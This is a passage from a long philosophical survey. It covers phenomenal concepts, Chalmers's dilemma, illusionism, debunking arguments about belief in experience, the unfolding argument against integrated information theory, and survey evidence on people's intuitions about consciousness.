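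Mary seems to learn more than this. If Chalmers forgot who he was, nobody else who knew all the objective facts could lack the same knowledge, whereas any number of colour scientists in black-and-white rooms could fail to know what it is like for Mary to see a tomato. Chalmers adds that Mary can learn something substantial by thinking "*this* state is such-and-such", where "such-and-such" describes how the state feels. If her concept of the feeling were just another "this", she would learn nothing.

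Papineau notes that "now" refers to a different time whenever someone uses it, while Mary's new concept refers to the same experience each time, so she can use it to collect information about that experience. Perry argues that pain seems separable from C-fibres because "this brain state" might have picked out some other state. Papineau rejects this explanation because when he is tempted by dualism, his thought is simply that pains aren't C-fibres.

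### Thoughts that contain what they are about

The sentence "'Zymurgy' has seven letters" contains the word it is about. In 2002 Papineau suggested that phenomenal concepts work rather like quotation marks. A thought about an experience would have the form "the experience: ___", with the gap filled by a current experience or an imagined version of one. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) defends a related account in which the experience is part of the thought and helps determine what the thought is about. Most concepts don't work like this. Balog's *Illusionism's discontent* gives the example of the concept of an atom, which consists of atoms, as everything in the brain does, but that has nothing to do with why it refers to them.

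Mary can't have the complete thought until she has had the experience that goes into it. Zombies seem conceivable because the concept of pain refers to pain by containing it, without describing what pain does, so we can't deduce from a physical description that pain must be present. Balog thinks this also explains why we seem to have direct insight into the nature of pain, since thinking about how pain feels involves that feeling. But having a state is different from analysing it, so we can't learn from this insight whether the state is physical.

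This explains the sense of revelation better than simple codes could, if a thought that contains an experience really gives us insight into it. Balog mentions that Levine doubts this, since a thing can be physically present in a thought without being present to the thinker.

A more practical problem is that Mary can think "I am not having that experience now, or even imagining it", and be right. This should be impossible if every thought about the experience has to contain a version of it. Papineau gave up his 2002 account partly for this reason. He now compares phenomenal concepts to the concepts we use to think about things we perceive. When you first see an unfamiliar bird, your brain stores a sensory template and attaches information to it, such as that the bird eats seeds. You can use the same template to think about your *experience* of the bird by attaching a different kind of information,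 such as that the experience stops when you close your eyes or goes fuzzy when you are tired. You can also move this information to a file with no sensory element, and Mary uses such a file when she thinks that she isn't having the experience.

In the new account, a phenomenal concept usually still involves a version of the experience it refers to, but that isn't what makes it refer to the experience. Papineau accepts that a word in some mental language could have served the same purpose. He thinks brains use experiences because an experience is always available when there is one to think about.

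### Why the identity seems false

Papineau thinks philosophers have misdescribed our reaction to "pain is N". Someone who believes that Cicero and Tully were two different Romans thinks "Cicero was Tully" is false, not that it is true but might have been false. In the same way, according to Papineau, zombies seem possible because even in the actual world pain seems different from any brain process. He has this intuition himself, although he is convinced it is wrong.

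Papineau thinks we resist identifying pain with a brain process because of what he calls the antipathetic fallacy. Thinking about pain by how it feels involves pain, or a faint imagined version of it, while thinking about neurons doesn't. So the scientific concept seems to leave out the pain, and we conclude that it must refer to something else. But nearly all concepts refer to things without involving them, just as we can think about measles without having it.

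This explanation handles the comparison with belief well, since there is little or no feeling to leave out when we describe a belief scientifically. It is less convincing about why the scientific concept should seem to refer to something else. If you smell coffee while reading the words "the smell of coffee", the words don't smell of anything, yet you don't doubt that they refer to what you smell. Something about descriptions of the brain in particular must make the mistake tempting. The intuition has also persisted after Papineau's diagnosis of it, and Kammerer raised the same difficulty for Armstrong's headless woman.

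### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do everything the strategy requires. Let C be the claim that people have concepts with the special feature, whatever it turns out to be. C has to be topic-neutral. It could say, for example, that some of our concepts contain the states they refer to. Chalmers also needs the idea of our *epistemic situation*, which covers whether our beliefs about experience are true, whether they are justified and whether they tell us anything substantial. The argument then goes as follows:

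1. Either we can conceive of zombies for whom C is false, or we can't.
2. If we can, physics doesn't explain C, just as it doesn't explain experience.
3. If we can't, then C is true of the zombies we conceive of.
4. Those zombies don't share our epistemic situation.
5. So if C is true of them, C doesn't explain our epistemic situation.
6. Therefore, either physics doesn't explain C, or C doesn't explain our epistemic situation.

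The argument is only about what we can conceive, so physicalists can't answer it just by saying that zombies are impossible.

Step 4 is the most open to dispute. Chalmers imagines Mary's zombie twin leaving her own black-and-white room. Zombie Mary gains the ability to sort red things by sight, and perhaps the knowledge that she is in "this state". But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so Chalmers thinks she has nothing more to learn. He also imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in any sense beyond functions. He thinks the zombie who says no is right, though he would side with the person who said yes if two humans had the same argument.

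Chalmers applies the dilemma to the idea that thoughts contain experiences. Suppose engineers build a machine whose thoughts contain some of its internal states. If they replaced one of these states with another that did the same job, we wouldn't expect the machine to know anything different. So the machine doesn't learn what a state is like merely because its thoughts contain that state. If we instead say the contained state is an experience, the thought might well reveal what it is like, but then we have assumed experience from the start.

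### Two replies

Balog accepts the conclusion in step 6 but denies that it threatens physicalism. She points out that C can be stated in two ways. In physical terms, C is the claim that certain neural states are parts of others. Physics can explain that, but C stated this way doesn't explain why Mary's new knowledge seems so substantial. In phenomenal terms, C is the claim that Mary's thought contains the feeling of seeing red, which explains what she learns but can't itself be explained by physics. If physicalism is true, though, the two statements describe the same fact. Chalmers has therefore found a second explanatory gap, and Balog thinks our phenomenal concepts are responsible for both. She rejects the further premise that an explanatory gap shows that something isn't physical.

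Chalmers had already objected that a reply like this makes the strategy useless. Physicalists who have independent reasons to reject that premise don't need phenomenal concepts to defend their view, and for those without such reasons, the second gap is a further reason to be dualists. Balog answers that he is assuming the premise in dispute. She calls the result a stalemate, because each side can defend itself from its own starting point. She thinks only a comparison of the two world views as wholes, including their simplicity and how they explain the effects of experience, could settle the matter.

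A stalemate is enough to block a proof that physicalism is false. But in Balog's account, the version of C that explains our puzzlement mentions feelings, so it isn't topic-neutral and doesn't solve the meta-problem.

Papineau rejects steps 2 and 4. If we think about our concepts by how it feels to use them, we can conceive of zombies that lack them. He says this new gap has the same harmless explanation as the old one, and that he is "happy to go on" if Chalmers asks about the next. Against step 4, he thinks Zombie Mary would be in the same position as Mary. She too would have to leave her room to get the new concept, and would then learn something she couldn't have expressed before. Zombie philosophers would also find it hard to believe that their inner states were physical, because the antipathetic fallacy would tempt them too.

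Papineau tests this reply on silicon copies of us that work as we do but are assumed not to be conscious. Physicalists may have to accept that such beings are possible. Their concepts would refer to silicon states that Papineau calls "schmonscious". Each group would lack something the other has, and neither would have a better kind of access to its own states. Chalmers objects that a similar proposal changes the subject, because when we conceive of a zombie, we imagine a being with an inner life much poorer than ours, not one that is equally rich but different.

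Papineau's reply is more useful than Balog's for explaining why people are puzzled, because it doesn't depend on anyone having experiences. But it raises a problem for realists, who need to say why our reasons for believing in experience are good ones if beings without experience would have the same reasons.

### Does an identity need explaining?

McLaughlin thinks psychophysical identities need justification but have no explanation. You can ask for evidence that Cicero was Tully, but no process made them the same man. If neuroscientists find that pain always occurs with some brain process N, he would justify "pain is N" as the best explanation of why the two occur together.

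The main alternative he considers is that basic laws connect brain states with separate experiences. He finds this "enormously implausible", largely because of its consequences for causation. Unless physicists had to include experiences among the causes of motion, a separate pain would not be needed to cause your wince. Some dualists suggest that the wince has two sufficient causes, one physical and one not. But when two people each fire a fatal shot at the same victim, removing one shot would at least slightly change when or how the victim died, whereas removing the pain would not change the wince at all. If pain is itself a brain state, it has all of that state's effects, and the problem disappears.

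This is a good reason for preferring the identity to dualism, but not to illusionism, since illusionists also think that physical states are the only causes. We also couldn't work out which identity to accept from correlations in humans. McLaughlin expects experiences to be neural states, because he thinks experiences are events and not dispositions or causal roles. Papineau leans towards functional states, which physically different creatures, like Levine's hydraulic aliens, could share.

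The physicalists Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker also reject Chalmers's claim that we could derive the facts about water, unlike those about pain, from physics by reasoning alone. If they are right, pain isn't special in lacking such a derivation. But Balog points to a difference that doesn't depend on derivations. Once we understand the chemistry, it makes no sense to suggest that water is a separate substance that merely accompanies H₂O, but it still makes sense to suggest that pain merely accompanies N.

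If Papineau is right that the explanatory gap only reflects our attraction to dualism, the demand for an explanation isn't good evidence against the claim that pain is N. But this would be an unusual identity, since people who accept it still find it incredible. McLaughlin agrees that he has to explain why, and thinks the answer lies in how the brain handles the two kinds of concept.

### Balog against illusionism

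Balog rejects Frankish's argument that felt qualities are probably an illusion because they resist physical explanation. She replies that our concepts would make felt qualities resist such explanation even if they were real and physical. She compares illusionism to the idea that the external world is an illusion. That idea also fits our evidence in a sense, but we shouldn't take it seriously until we have exhausted every alternative. If she had to choose, she would give up physicalism rather than felt qualities.

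Balog also asks how we could represent felt qualities if nothing has them. We can think about unicorns because we can build the idea from others, such as a horse and a horn. Our concept of how red looks seems too simple to be built this way. Balog thinks it would be a miracle if this concept referred to a quality that nothing has. If it refers to no quality at all, our thoughts about experience are meaningless, or "mental junk".

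The second possibility isn't as bad as Balog suggests. Schwarz's tags would help a robot learn from its camera even if they described nothing, and they might leave it puzzled about its own perception. But Frankish says that introspection *misrepresents* our states as having felt qualities. That requires more content than a bare tag has, so he still needs an answer to Balog.

Balog also objects to Frankish's view that zombies have an inner life like ours. She takes it to imply that zombies in the usual sense are inconceivable, and thinks this undermines his own argument. If they are inconceivable, there is much less reason to think that felt qualities resist physical explanation, and physicalists can go back to being realists. Frankish can answer that by "inner life" he means the functional kind, which zombies have by definition, and that we can still conceive of them without felt qualities.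 Balog would then complain that he has only given the phrase "what it is like" a new meaning.

*The Abolition of Phenomena* (Balog, 2023) argues that strong illusionism also undermines the moral concerns of those who hold it.

### Is there a middle position?

Illusionists object that physicalist realists can't say what they are realists about. Frankish's blog post *Qualia* (2007) distinguishes three ideas of a felt quality. "Classic" qualia are intrinsic, subjective and impossible to describe. "Zero" qualia are just whatever properties make us judge that we have classic ones. Most physicalists want "diet" qualia, which really do feel like something but have none of the features that make classic qualia hard to fit into physics. Frankish says he understands the first two ideas but not the third. He developed this doubt in *Quining diet qualia* (Frankish, 2012) and later put it to weak illusionists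 as a challenge.

Some opponents of physicalism agree that there is no tenable position between illusionism and rejecting physicalism. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, accepts that if physicalism is true, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion, but he rejects physicalism. Chalmers has said that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

McLaughlin holds the kind of view they think is unstable. He denies that any quality is essentially private or indescribable, but insists that pain feels like something. People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt it, and nothing we could say would give them our understanding of what it is like. McLaughlin thinks this is the truth behind the idea that the feeling of pain is indescribable. But he expects the property these people have never experienced to be a neural one, which scientists could describe completely.

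This does give him a notion of experience between the classic one and the merely functional one. Pain is whatever property we pick out when we attend to it and think *this*. People referred to water in a similar way before they knew any chemistry, and they were right that it existed even though they couldn't define its nature.

Frankish can agree that people with this condition lack a neural property that the rest of us have. He would call it quasi-phenomenal and say that we misrepresent it as a felt quality. The two sides could therefore agree about everything in the brain and still disagree about what our concept of pain requires. If the concept leaves out the physical nature of pain, as our everyday concept of water leaves out hydrogen, a neural state can be what it refers to. But if the concept presents pain as a simple quality that no neural state could have, nothing in the brain fits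 it, and Frankish is right that pain in that sense doesn't exist. Papineau can keep his realism because he treats the belief that pain isn't physical as a mistake about pain, not as part of the concept. Neither he nor Frankish has a clear test for whether that belief is part of the concept.

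## Does a physical explanation of our beliefs about experience undermine them?

Suppose neuroscientists fully explain why Bob believes that his pain feels like something, in terms of neurons and self-models and without mentioning feelings. Many illusionists think Bob would then no longer have a good reason for his belief. Whether they are right depends largely on what effects experience has, if it exists.

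### Two arguments

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Chalmers formulates one about experience, although he doesn't accept it:

1. Some correct explanation of our beliefs about experience is independent of experience.
2. If our beliefs about something have a correct explanation that is independent of it, they are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about experience are not justified.

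Experience could still exist despite this. Someone who believes, on the basis of a coin flip, that the number of stars is even might be right, but they have no good reason for their belief. If our belief in experience were similarly unfounded, it would be natural to give it up.

People have used similar arguments against belief in gods and in objective moral truths. Perhaps people believe in gods because they tend to see intentions behind storms and illnesses. If that tendency would have produced the belief whether or not any gods existed, the belief is not evidence for them. The philosopher Richard Joyce argues that moral beliefs are unjustified because they result from evolutionary pressures. Sharon Street argues that if there were objective moral truths, evolution would have made our beliefs about them unreliable. For example, parents who thought they ought to care for their children probably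 had more surviving descendants, whether or not that belief was objectively true.

The comparison with gods is imperfect. A god would be separate from the believer's brain, so a psychological explanation of belief in gods could leave gods out. Physicalist realists, however, think experience is one of the brain processes that explain our beliefs about it.

Chalmers also formulates a coincidence argument, which is about whether our intuitions are correct, not whether our beliefs are justified:

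1. Some explanation of our intuitions about experience is independent of experience.
2. If so, and if the intuitions are correct, they are correct by coincidence.
3. If the intuitions are correct, it is not by coincidence.
4. So the intuitions are not correct.

### What "independent" means

Both arguments depend on the word "independent", which Chalmers thinks could mean several things. We can see how these meanings differ by applying each one to an explanation of our beliefs about tables.

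| Kind of independence | What it means |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | The explanation doesn't mention tables |
| Modal | Everything in the explanation could have existed without tables |
| Causal | Tables play no part in causing anything in the explanation |
| Constitutive | Tables don't make up anything in the explanation, and nothing in it makes up tables |

We can explain Bob's belief that there is a table in front of him by describing activity in his visual system. This explanation doesn't mention tables, and the same activity could occur in a hallucination. But if a table caused the activity, his belief is still well founded. A physicist could also describe the particles in front of Bob without using the word "table", but those particles make up the table. Chalmers concludes that an explanation threatens a belief only if it has something like both causal and constitutive independence, meaning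 that the thing believed in neither causes what the explanation describes nor is made up of it. A solution to the meta-problem would explain our beliefs about experience without mentioning experience, but that doesn't guarantee either kind of independence.

This helps physicalist realists. If McLaughlin is right that pain is a brain state, an explanation that includes that brain state includes pain. Physicalists can also accept that the argument discredits the belief that pain is non-physical and still believe that people feel pain. Their defence requires a brain state to fit our concept of pain, which Frankish denies. But the two arguments are a more serious threat to people who think that experience is something more than brain processes.

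### From the feeling to the neurons

Graziano raises the same difficulty by asking how a feeling could affect neurons. Most theories of consciousness try to explain how neurons produce a feeling, a step he calls Arrow A. They rarely explain how the feeling changes neural activity, which he calls Arrow B. If a person talks about a feeling because they have it, the feeling must excite some neurons and inhibit others, in exactly the pattern that encodes information about the feeling.

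Graziano thinks a non-physical feeling could affect Bob's beliefs only if his brain had receptors for it, just as light needs the rods and cones in his eyes. Neurons would have to respond to the feeling itself, not just to the electric fields, oscillations or quantum states that supposedly produce it. Nobody has discovered such receptors, and Graziano thinks the idea sounds like pseudoscience. Without them, Bob might have a magnificent experience, but it couldn't be the reason he believes he has one or describes it as he does.

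A dualist could reply that not every influence needs a receptor. Electric charges act on one another directly, and perhaps experience acts on neurons in the same way. But then scientists should be able to detect its effects on neurons. Physicalist realists have an easier answer, because a feeling that is itself neural activity can affect other neurons in the ordinary way. They only have to explain how the brain encodes information about the feeling, when it doesn't encode information about its own blood flow.

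### The zombie's philosophy papers

Some dualists accept that Arrow B doesn't exist and that experience has no physical effects. Jackson once defended this view, called epiphenomenalism, and the artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks it in *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008).

Yudkowsky thinks epiphenomenalism is tempting because people picture consciousness as an inner listener who hears their thoughts but doesn't produce them, so it seems that the listener could disappear without changing anything. He objects that people also notice themselves listening, and can say out loud "I am aware that I am aware". He compares consciousness to a black box that aliens leave in your house. You prod it, nothing happens, and you conclude that it has no effects. But it does have an effect, because you can see it. The aliens also left a second box that really has no effects, so you don't know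 it is there.

A zombie twin of Chalmers would write the same papers about consciousness as Chalmers does, and for the same physical reasons. Chalmers accepted this in his early work and called it "at once delightful and disturbing". Yudkowsky concludes that the physical part of Chalmers, which writes the papers, has no good reason for what it writes. On his view, the papers' claims about consciousness are false in the zombie world and true in ours only by "a separate and additional miracle".

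Yudkowsky also objects that epiphenomenalists have to assume too much. They must assume that experiences have no physical effects, that our talk about experience has an unrelated physical cause, and that there are laws that happen to make the talk true. Physicalists and dualists who think the mind acts on the body need fewer assumptions, because both can say that consciousness causes people to talk about it.

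This is a strong objection to epiphenomenalism, but Yudkowsky also presents it as an objection to the possibility of zombies. Someone can accept that zombies are possible without being an epiphenomenalist. Perhaps experience causes some physical events in our world, and something else would cause the same events in a zombie world.

*P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, tries to explain why creatures without experience would talk about experience, without assuming that they would. Suppose such a creature sees a rose, and someone asks how it knows the rose is red. It may know no biology, so it can't mention its photoreceptors. It can tell deliberate speech from a muscle spasm, so it won't say its mouth just moved. It would probably report receiving visual information detailed enough to draw the rose from. It can take in a whole scene in a tenth of a second, so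 the colours in this information can't be numbers it has to work out one by one. It would have to say that each colour was immediately and irreducibly obvious, which is very close to what people say about the redness of red.

This supports the first premise of both arguments and gives epiphenomenalists the physical cause they need. But it would still be, in the post's words, a "baffling coincidence" that we both claim to have experience and actually have it.

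### If there is no such explanation

Realists could deny that anyone will ever explain our intuitions in topic-neutral terms. They would have to say that experience changes what people do, and that its effects follow no pattern we could describe without mentioning experience. Then our intuitions would not be right by luck, because experience would help to cause them.

This view is risky because it depends on brain science failing to explain our beliefs about experience. Chalmers accepts that it is possible but says it is far from clear how it would work. The robot's simple codes already explain why inverted spectra seem possible, and each further explanation like this would make the view less plausible.

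### Laws connecting the brain with experience

Realists could instead accept the explanation and add that laws of nature connect the processes it describes with experience. Whenever Bob's brain is in the state that makes him judge that he is in pain, a law would ensure that he feels pain. His judgements would then reliably match his experience, just as two clocks can always agree without either affecting the other.

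We can still ask why Bob has the right laws. The laws could have connected his brain state with pleasure, or with no experience at all, and he would have made the same judgement. Chalmers replies that any belief that depends on laws of nature arguably involves some luck. For example, Bob can see the table only because light behaves as it does.

However, the two cases are different. If light behaved differently, different signals would reach Bob's brain and his beliefs would probably change, whereas his beliefs would stay exactly the same if the laws connecting his brain with pain were different. So the laws explain why Bob's judgements are regularly right, but not why the laws suit his judgements. A deeper principle might explain that, but nobody has found one.

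### Experience as a working part

The reply Chalmers finds most promising, for physicalists and dualists alike, is realizationism, the view that experience carries out some of the processes behind our reports. A topic-neutral explanation allows this because it doesn't specify what the parts of a process are, so some of them may be experiences.

Interactionist dualists think that non-physical experiences cause physical events in the brain. In their view, a burn causes an experience of pain, which then helps make neurons fire and the hand pull away. Panpsychists think that experience exists throughout nature, in a very simple form even in the smallest things. Physics describes an electron by what it does, such as repelling other electrons. Some panpsychists suggest that what does the repelling is a simple kind of experience. If so, experience moves matter without breaking any physical laws,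 because the laws describe its effects.

Both views include an Arrow B, but they have trouble placing it correctly. If interactionists are right, some neurons fire in ways that physical causes don't fully explain, and neuroscientists have found no clear case of this. Panpsychists have to explain how vast numbers of tiny experiences combine into Bob's experience of an apple. Chalmers adds that they must also show how the combined experience helps to cause Bob's reports. If the tiny experiences already cause all the physical effects, it is hard to see what is left for Bob's experience to cause.

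Theories that link consciousness to quantum collapse have a similar problem. In a collapse, one of several possible outcomes becomes the actual one. But Bob may say "I am conscious" in many of the possible outcomes, so selecting one of them doesn't explain why he says it.

Even if experience helps cause our reports of it, those reports might still be true only by luck. Workshops could build talking puppets from the same design, using whatever material they have, with gears that make each puppet say "I am made of wood". In a wooden puppet, the wood does cause the words, because the gears' wooden teeth push one another. But a steel puppet says the same words, so the wooden one is right only by luck. If something else could do the job that experience does in Bob, his claim to have experience is also true only by luck.

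One way to remove the luck is to argue, as the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch does, that experiences have their causal powers by nature. On this view, pain naturally makes people avoid whatever causes it, which would rule out Goff's imaginary people, who scream because a wound feels wonderful. On a stronger version, only experience could have the powers that produce our reports, so those reports would be good evidence of experience.

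White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, points out that Mørch is concerned with how people seek and avoid things, not with why they find consciousness puzzling. He also finds it unclear what would support the stronger version. Shlegeris's small program already makes a few of the same judgements about experience as people, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. White thinks realists need only claim that experience sometimes produces such reports. That is more plausible, but Bob then needs a reason to think that experience produces his own reports.

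Physicalists can have the same problem. If pain is a particular biological state, a silicon copy of Bob would say it was in pain without being in that state. Papineau answered that the copy's concepts would refer to its own silicon states. This is like changing the puppets' words to "I am made of *this*", which is true whatever the puppet is made of. The words are no longer true by luck, but only because they now contain less information about the material.

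Physicalists who identify pain with a functional state avoid the problem more directly, since on their view any copy that works as Bob does will be in pain. In 1975, the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker gave a similar argument for functionalism. He argued that if an unconscious being could work as we do and have the same beliefs, we couldn't know that we are conscious. A dualist can reply that we might know it in some way that doesn't depend on how our beliefs arise.

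### Knowing experience directly

Chalmers suggested such a way in his early work. He argued that Bob is justified in believing he has a red experience because he has one and is directly acquainted with it, whatever caused the belief. Bob's zombie twin lacks this justification. Chalmers also thinks an experience can be part of a belief about it. If so, the zombie doesn't have the same belief as Bob, and no explanation of Bob's belief can be completely independent of experience.

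This could answer the debunking argument. Some philosophers think that a belief is justified only if it has the right kind of cause, but debunkers can't assume this without argument. But Chalmers accepts that neither point answers the coincidence argument, which concerns the dispositions to judge and speak that Bob shares with his twin.

Yudkowsky makes a similar objection. Chalmers wrote that the question is whether *he* is justified, not whether his brain is. But he wrote this in a physical book, and his zombie twin would have written it too. If acquaintance has no effect on the brain, it can't be the reason anyone writes about acquaintance. Chalmers might know that he is conscious, but it would be luck that what he wrote matched what he knew. For this not to be luck, acquaintance would have to help cause what people say.

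### The unfolding argument

Integrated information theory is a useful test of these replies because its supporters accept that an unconscious system could make the same reports as a conscious one. The theory assigns each system a score, φ (phi), for how much the interactions among its parts add to what the parts do separately. Under the theory, a system with a score of zero is not conscious.

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, an early account of the theory, gives the example of a light detector that switches on an output. The output has no effect on the detector, so the pair scores zero. Any feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, also scores zero, however complicated it is. A recurrent network contains loops that let its parts affect one another, so it can score above zero.

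*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares two small networks that behave alike in one respect but have different scores. Each has four units that can be on or off. In the recurrent network, each unit is supposed to switch on if an odd number of the other three are on. The four units follow this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time.

After two steps, the first unit tends to return to its original state. The other three units all took account of its state at the first step, but took account of each other's states only twice. Anything counted twice makes no difference to whether a total is odd or even, so only the first unit's state matters. To find out how often it returns to that state, we double each accuracy and subtract 1:

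0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155

The first unit therefore matches its original state (1 + 0.155) ÷ 2 of the time, or about 58%.

In the feedforward network, the units form a chain. Each copies the one before it and is right about 69.7% of the time. After two steps, the third unit matches the first unit's original state if both copies were right or both were wrong:

0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.58

Someone who saw only how the starting state affects the result two steps later couldn't tell the networks apart, but only the recurrent one scores above zero. The match is limited, because the networks behave differently after one step or after three.

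The paper also proves, more generally, that any network of a certain type, with *n* units running for *T* steps, can be matched by a feedforward network with *n*(*T* + 1) units. The feedforward network produces the same final states with the same probabilities, and it always scores zero. It has a separate layer of units for each moment, so 100 units running for 1,000 steps become 100,100 units.

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue from the possibility of such copies against every theory that bases consciousness on causal structure. These include recurrent processing theory, which holds that seeing becomes conscious when later stages of visual processing send signals back to earlier ones. Researchers test these theories using what people report, or measurements that reliably accompany those reports. Doerig and colleagues treat each experiment as testing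 a relation between inputs and outputs, even if some inputs come from electrodes in the brain. A feedforward network can reproduce any of these relations as accurately as we like.

So for every system whose reports support integrated information theory, there could be another that makes the same reports but has a score of zero. If we believe the second system's reports, the theory is false. If we dismiss them because its score is zero, we have assumed that the theory is true. Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are "either false or outside the realm of science".

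Supporters of the theory accept that such copies are possible. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* says that an unconscious feedforward system could do anything a conscious recurrent one does. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, explains that consciousness in this theory depends on what a system is, not on what it does. She thinks scientists should test the theory on healthy adults, whose experience confirms their reports. The theory can explain, for example, why the cerebellum, whose wiring is modular and mostly feedforward, seems to contribute nothing to experience. It also predicts that changing the connections between neurons can change experience even if the neurons' activity stays the same.

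*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* replies more practically that a feedforward copy of a human brain might need "supra-astronomical resources" and would tend to stop matching the brain if someone interfered with it. The resource claim may be exaggerated. If neurons were as simple as the units in the 2026 proof, copying 86 billion of them running for 300 steps would take about 26 trillion units, which is impractical but not astronomical. Real neurons are much more complicated, though. The objection about interference is stronger, because a copy that behaves like a brain only under certain conditions is not a complete substitute for one.

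As an argument about testing, the unfolding argument also seems to prove too much, because it would count against global workspace theory as well. A giant look-up table with a response to every possible input could match a person's reports without containing anything we would normally call a global workspace. *When philosophical nuance matters* suggests that Doerig and colleagues describe functions too coarsely. A functionalist can also care about how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs.

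The theory still makes our reports of consciousness true by luck. Chalmers argues that a single computational explanation may account for the reports of both the recurrent and the feedforward system, without integration playing an essential role. Bob's report that he is conscious would then be true only because his brain happens to use loops. Supporters could reply that the loops do cause Bob's reports, as the wood causes the wooden puppet's words. Chalmers finds it far from obvious how a high φ would cause them, and the steel puppet shows why Bob's reports could still be true by luck even if it did.

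*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) argues that the theory undermines itself. Its supporters start from axioms about experience that they reach by introspection. If consciousness has no influence on what people report, we can't trust their reports about it, including the ones that support the axioms. Albantakis's appeal to first-person experience resembles Chalmers's appeal to acquaintance and has the same weakness. Each of us may be sure from our own experience that we are conscious, but scientists can use the axioms only once somebody has reported them.

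### Choosing the right explanation

White thinks debunkers draw their conclusion too quickly. Dualists, physicalist realists and illusionists can each explain why people find consciousness puzzling. They might agree about the structure of the process behind this puzzlement and still disagree about whether it involves non-physical experiences, physical experiences or no experiences at all. White argues that we can't tell which explanation is correct without first taking a position on the hard problem, so we can't use a solution to the meta-problem to choose that position.

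He also argues that debunking arguments show less than they seem to. A process without experience could have produced our reports, but this means only that the reports don't settle whether one did. In the same way, a street-cleaning lorry could have made the pavement wet, but that doesn't show that it hasn't rained.

This is a good defence for realists who think that experience helps to produce our reports, because they have a rival to the explanation without experience. It doesn't help those who say that experience merely accompanies the process. They accept that physical causes fully explain the reports, so the reports give them no reason to believe in experience, just as a wet pavement gives us no reason to think it has rained if we know that the lorry has just soaked it.

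White replies that reports aren't our only evidence. We can also reflect on our experiences, and nobody has found a widely accepted physical account of them. But the debunker also explains the judgements we make when we reflect, so those judgements can't count as separate evidence unless acquaintance supports them. The lack of an accepted account is separate evidence, but weak, because illusionists expect it too.

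White is also too pessimistic about research. Scientists could find a complete topic-neutral explanation of our intuitions without deciding whether experience is physical. Finding one would refute realists who say that none exists. Scientists could also look for neurons that fire without sufficient physical causes, as some interactionists expect. We could not use such discoveries to decide between physicalist realism, illusionism and panpsychism, so White's pessimism may be justified there.

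### Can illusionists trust their own evidence?

Tartaglia agrees that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion but thinks physicalists can't say so without damaging their own position. Suppose you close your eyes and seem to see a vivid red patch. Physicalist illusionists think you are only inclined to judge that there is one. Tartaglia objects that this inclination would then have no rational basis. He compares it to Tourette's syndrome, because something in your wiring almost compels you to say, sincerely, that there is a red patch.

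Illusionists could accept much of this, since they already think we have no good reason to believe in felt qualities. But they would deny that the judgement is like an involuntary outburst. The judgement normally occurs when the brain is in a certain state, so other people can learn something from it even if it describes that state wrongly.

Tartaglia also has a more ambitious objection. People worked out what the physical world is like from conscious experience. If our judgements about experience are completely unreliable, he argues, we should lose confidence in physics, and therefore in the physicalism that led illusionists to their view. He compares this to discovering that Egyptologists had relied for a thousand years on a completely unreliable book. He also thinks illusionists can't keep the shapes we seem to experience while rejecting the colours, because the shapes are part of the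 illusion too.

Physicists, however, rely on judgements about thermometers and telescopes, not on judgements about what it is like to look at them. Schwarz's robot could read a thermometer correctly even though its tags described nothing in the physical world. A closer comparison is a book about Egypt whose author wrongly believed that spirits had dictated it. We should reject the author's claims about the spirits, but we can still check the book's dates against the tombs.

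Tartaglia anticipates a reply of this kind and argues that we are aware of our experiences, and so can reason about them, only through their felt aspects. But the robot can reason from its camera's signals without being aware of any felt aspect, so he would need to show that people can't do the same. Illusionists can say that a belief about a thermometer is justified because thermometers reliably cause such beliefs, and that a belief in felt qualities is not justified because no felt qualities cause it. This position is consistent, but it assumes that beliefs get their justification from their causes. Someone who thinks Bob's belief about the thermometer's reading is justified partly by what it is like for him to see it will reject that assumption, as Chalmers did when he appealed to acquaintance.

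## What people and machines report about experience

The debunking arguments rely on the premise that people find consciousness puzzling, which researchers have tested. Their results also bear on what causes the puzzlement, because the proposed explanations differ on who should feel it. If Schwarz is right that it comes from how perception works, any reflective being that perceives as we do should feel some of it. If it comes from an innate theory of appearance, as Kammerer proposes, nearly everyone should feel it too. Fernando's group expects it only in people with language. And if people learn the idea of experience from those around them, which Graziano thinks unlikely, puzzlement should vary between cultures.

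Problem intuitions are only dispositions, as Chalmers notes in *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?* (2020), so someone can have one without ever having considered the question. A survey therefore can't establish how widespread they are just by counting people who say they are puzzled.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem, and about 30% towards the view that there isn't. About 16% thought zombies inconceivable, 37% conceivable but impossible, and 24% possible. Only about 32% rejected physicalism about the mind, which means many physicalists must accept that there is a hard problem. We can't tell from the survey whether years of studying philosophy and its thought experiments make people puzzled, or whether philosophy attracts people who already are.

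### What people think science can't explain

For *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) asked 317 people recruited online about 46 mental phenomena, such as falling in love and reaching for objects. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that science could one day fully explain each one. They then rated the same phenomena on one other dimension, such as complexity or how much each involved a feeling that only the person having it could know.

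The more an item seemed to involve a private feeling, the less people thought science could explain it. The correlation across items was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Complexity was almost unrelated to their answers, with a correlation of −0.06. In a second study, 218 people rated different aspects of private feeling separately. The best predictor was whether an outside observer could ever truly know that someone was having the experience. Ratings of whether there is something it is like to have the experience added no predictive power once the analysis included the other aspects, but all the aspects were so closely related that their effects are hard to separate.

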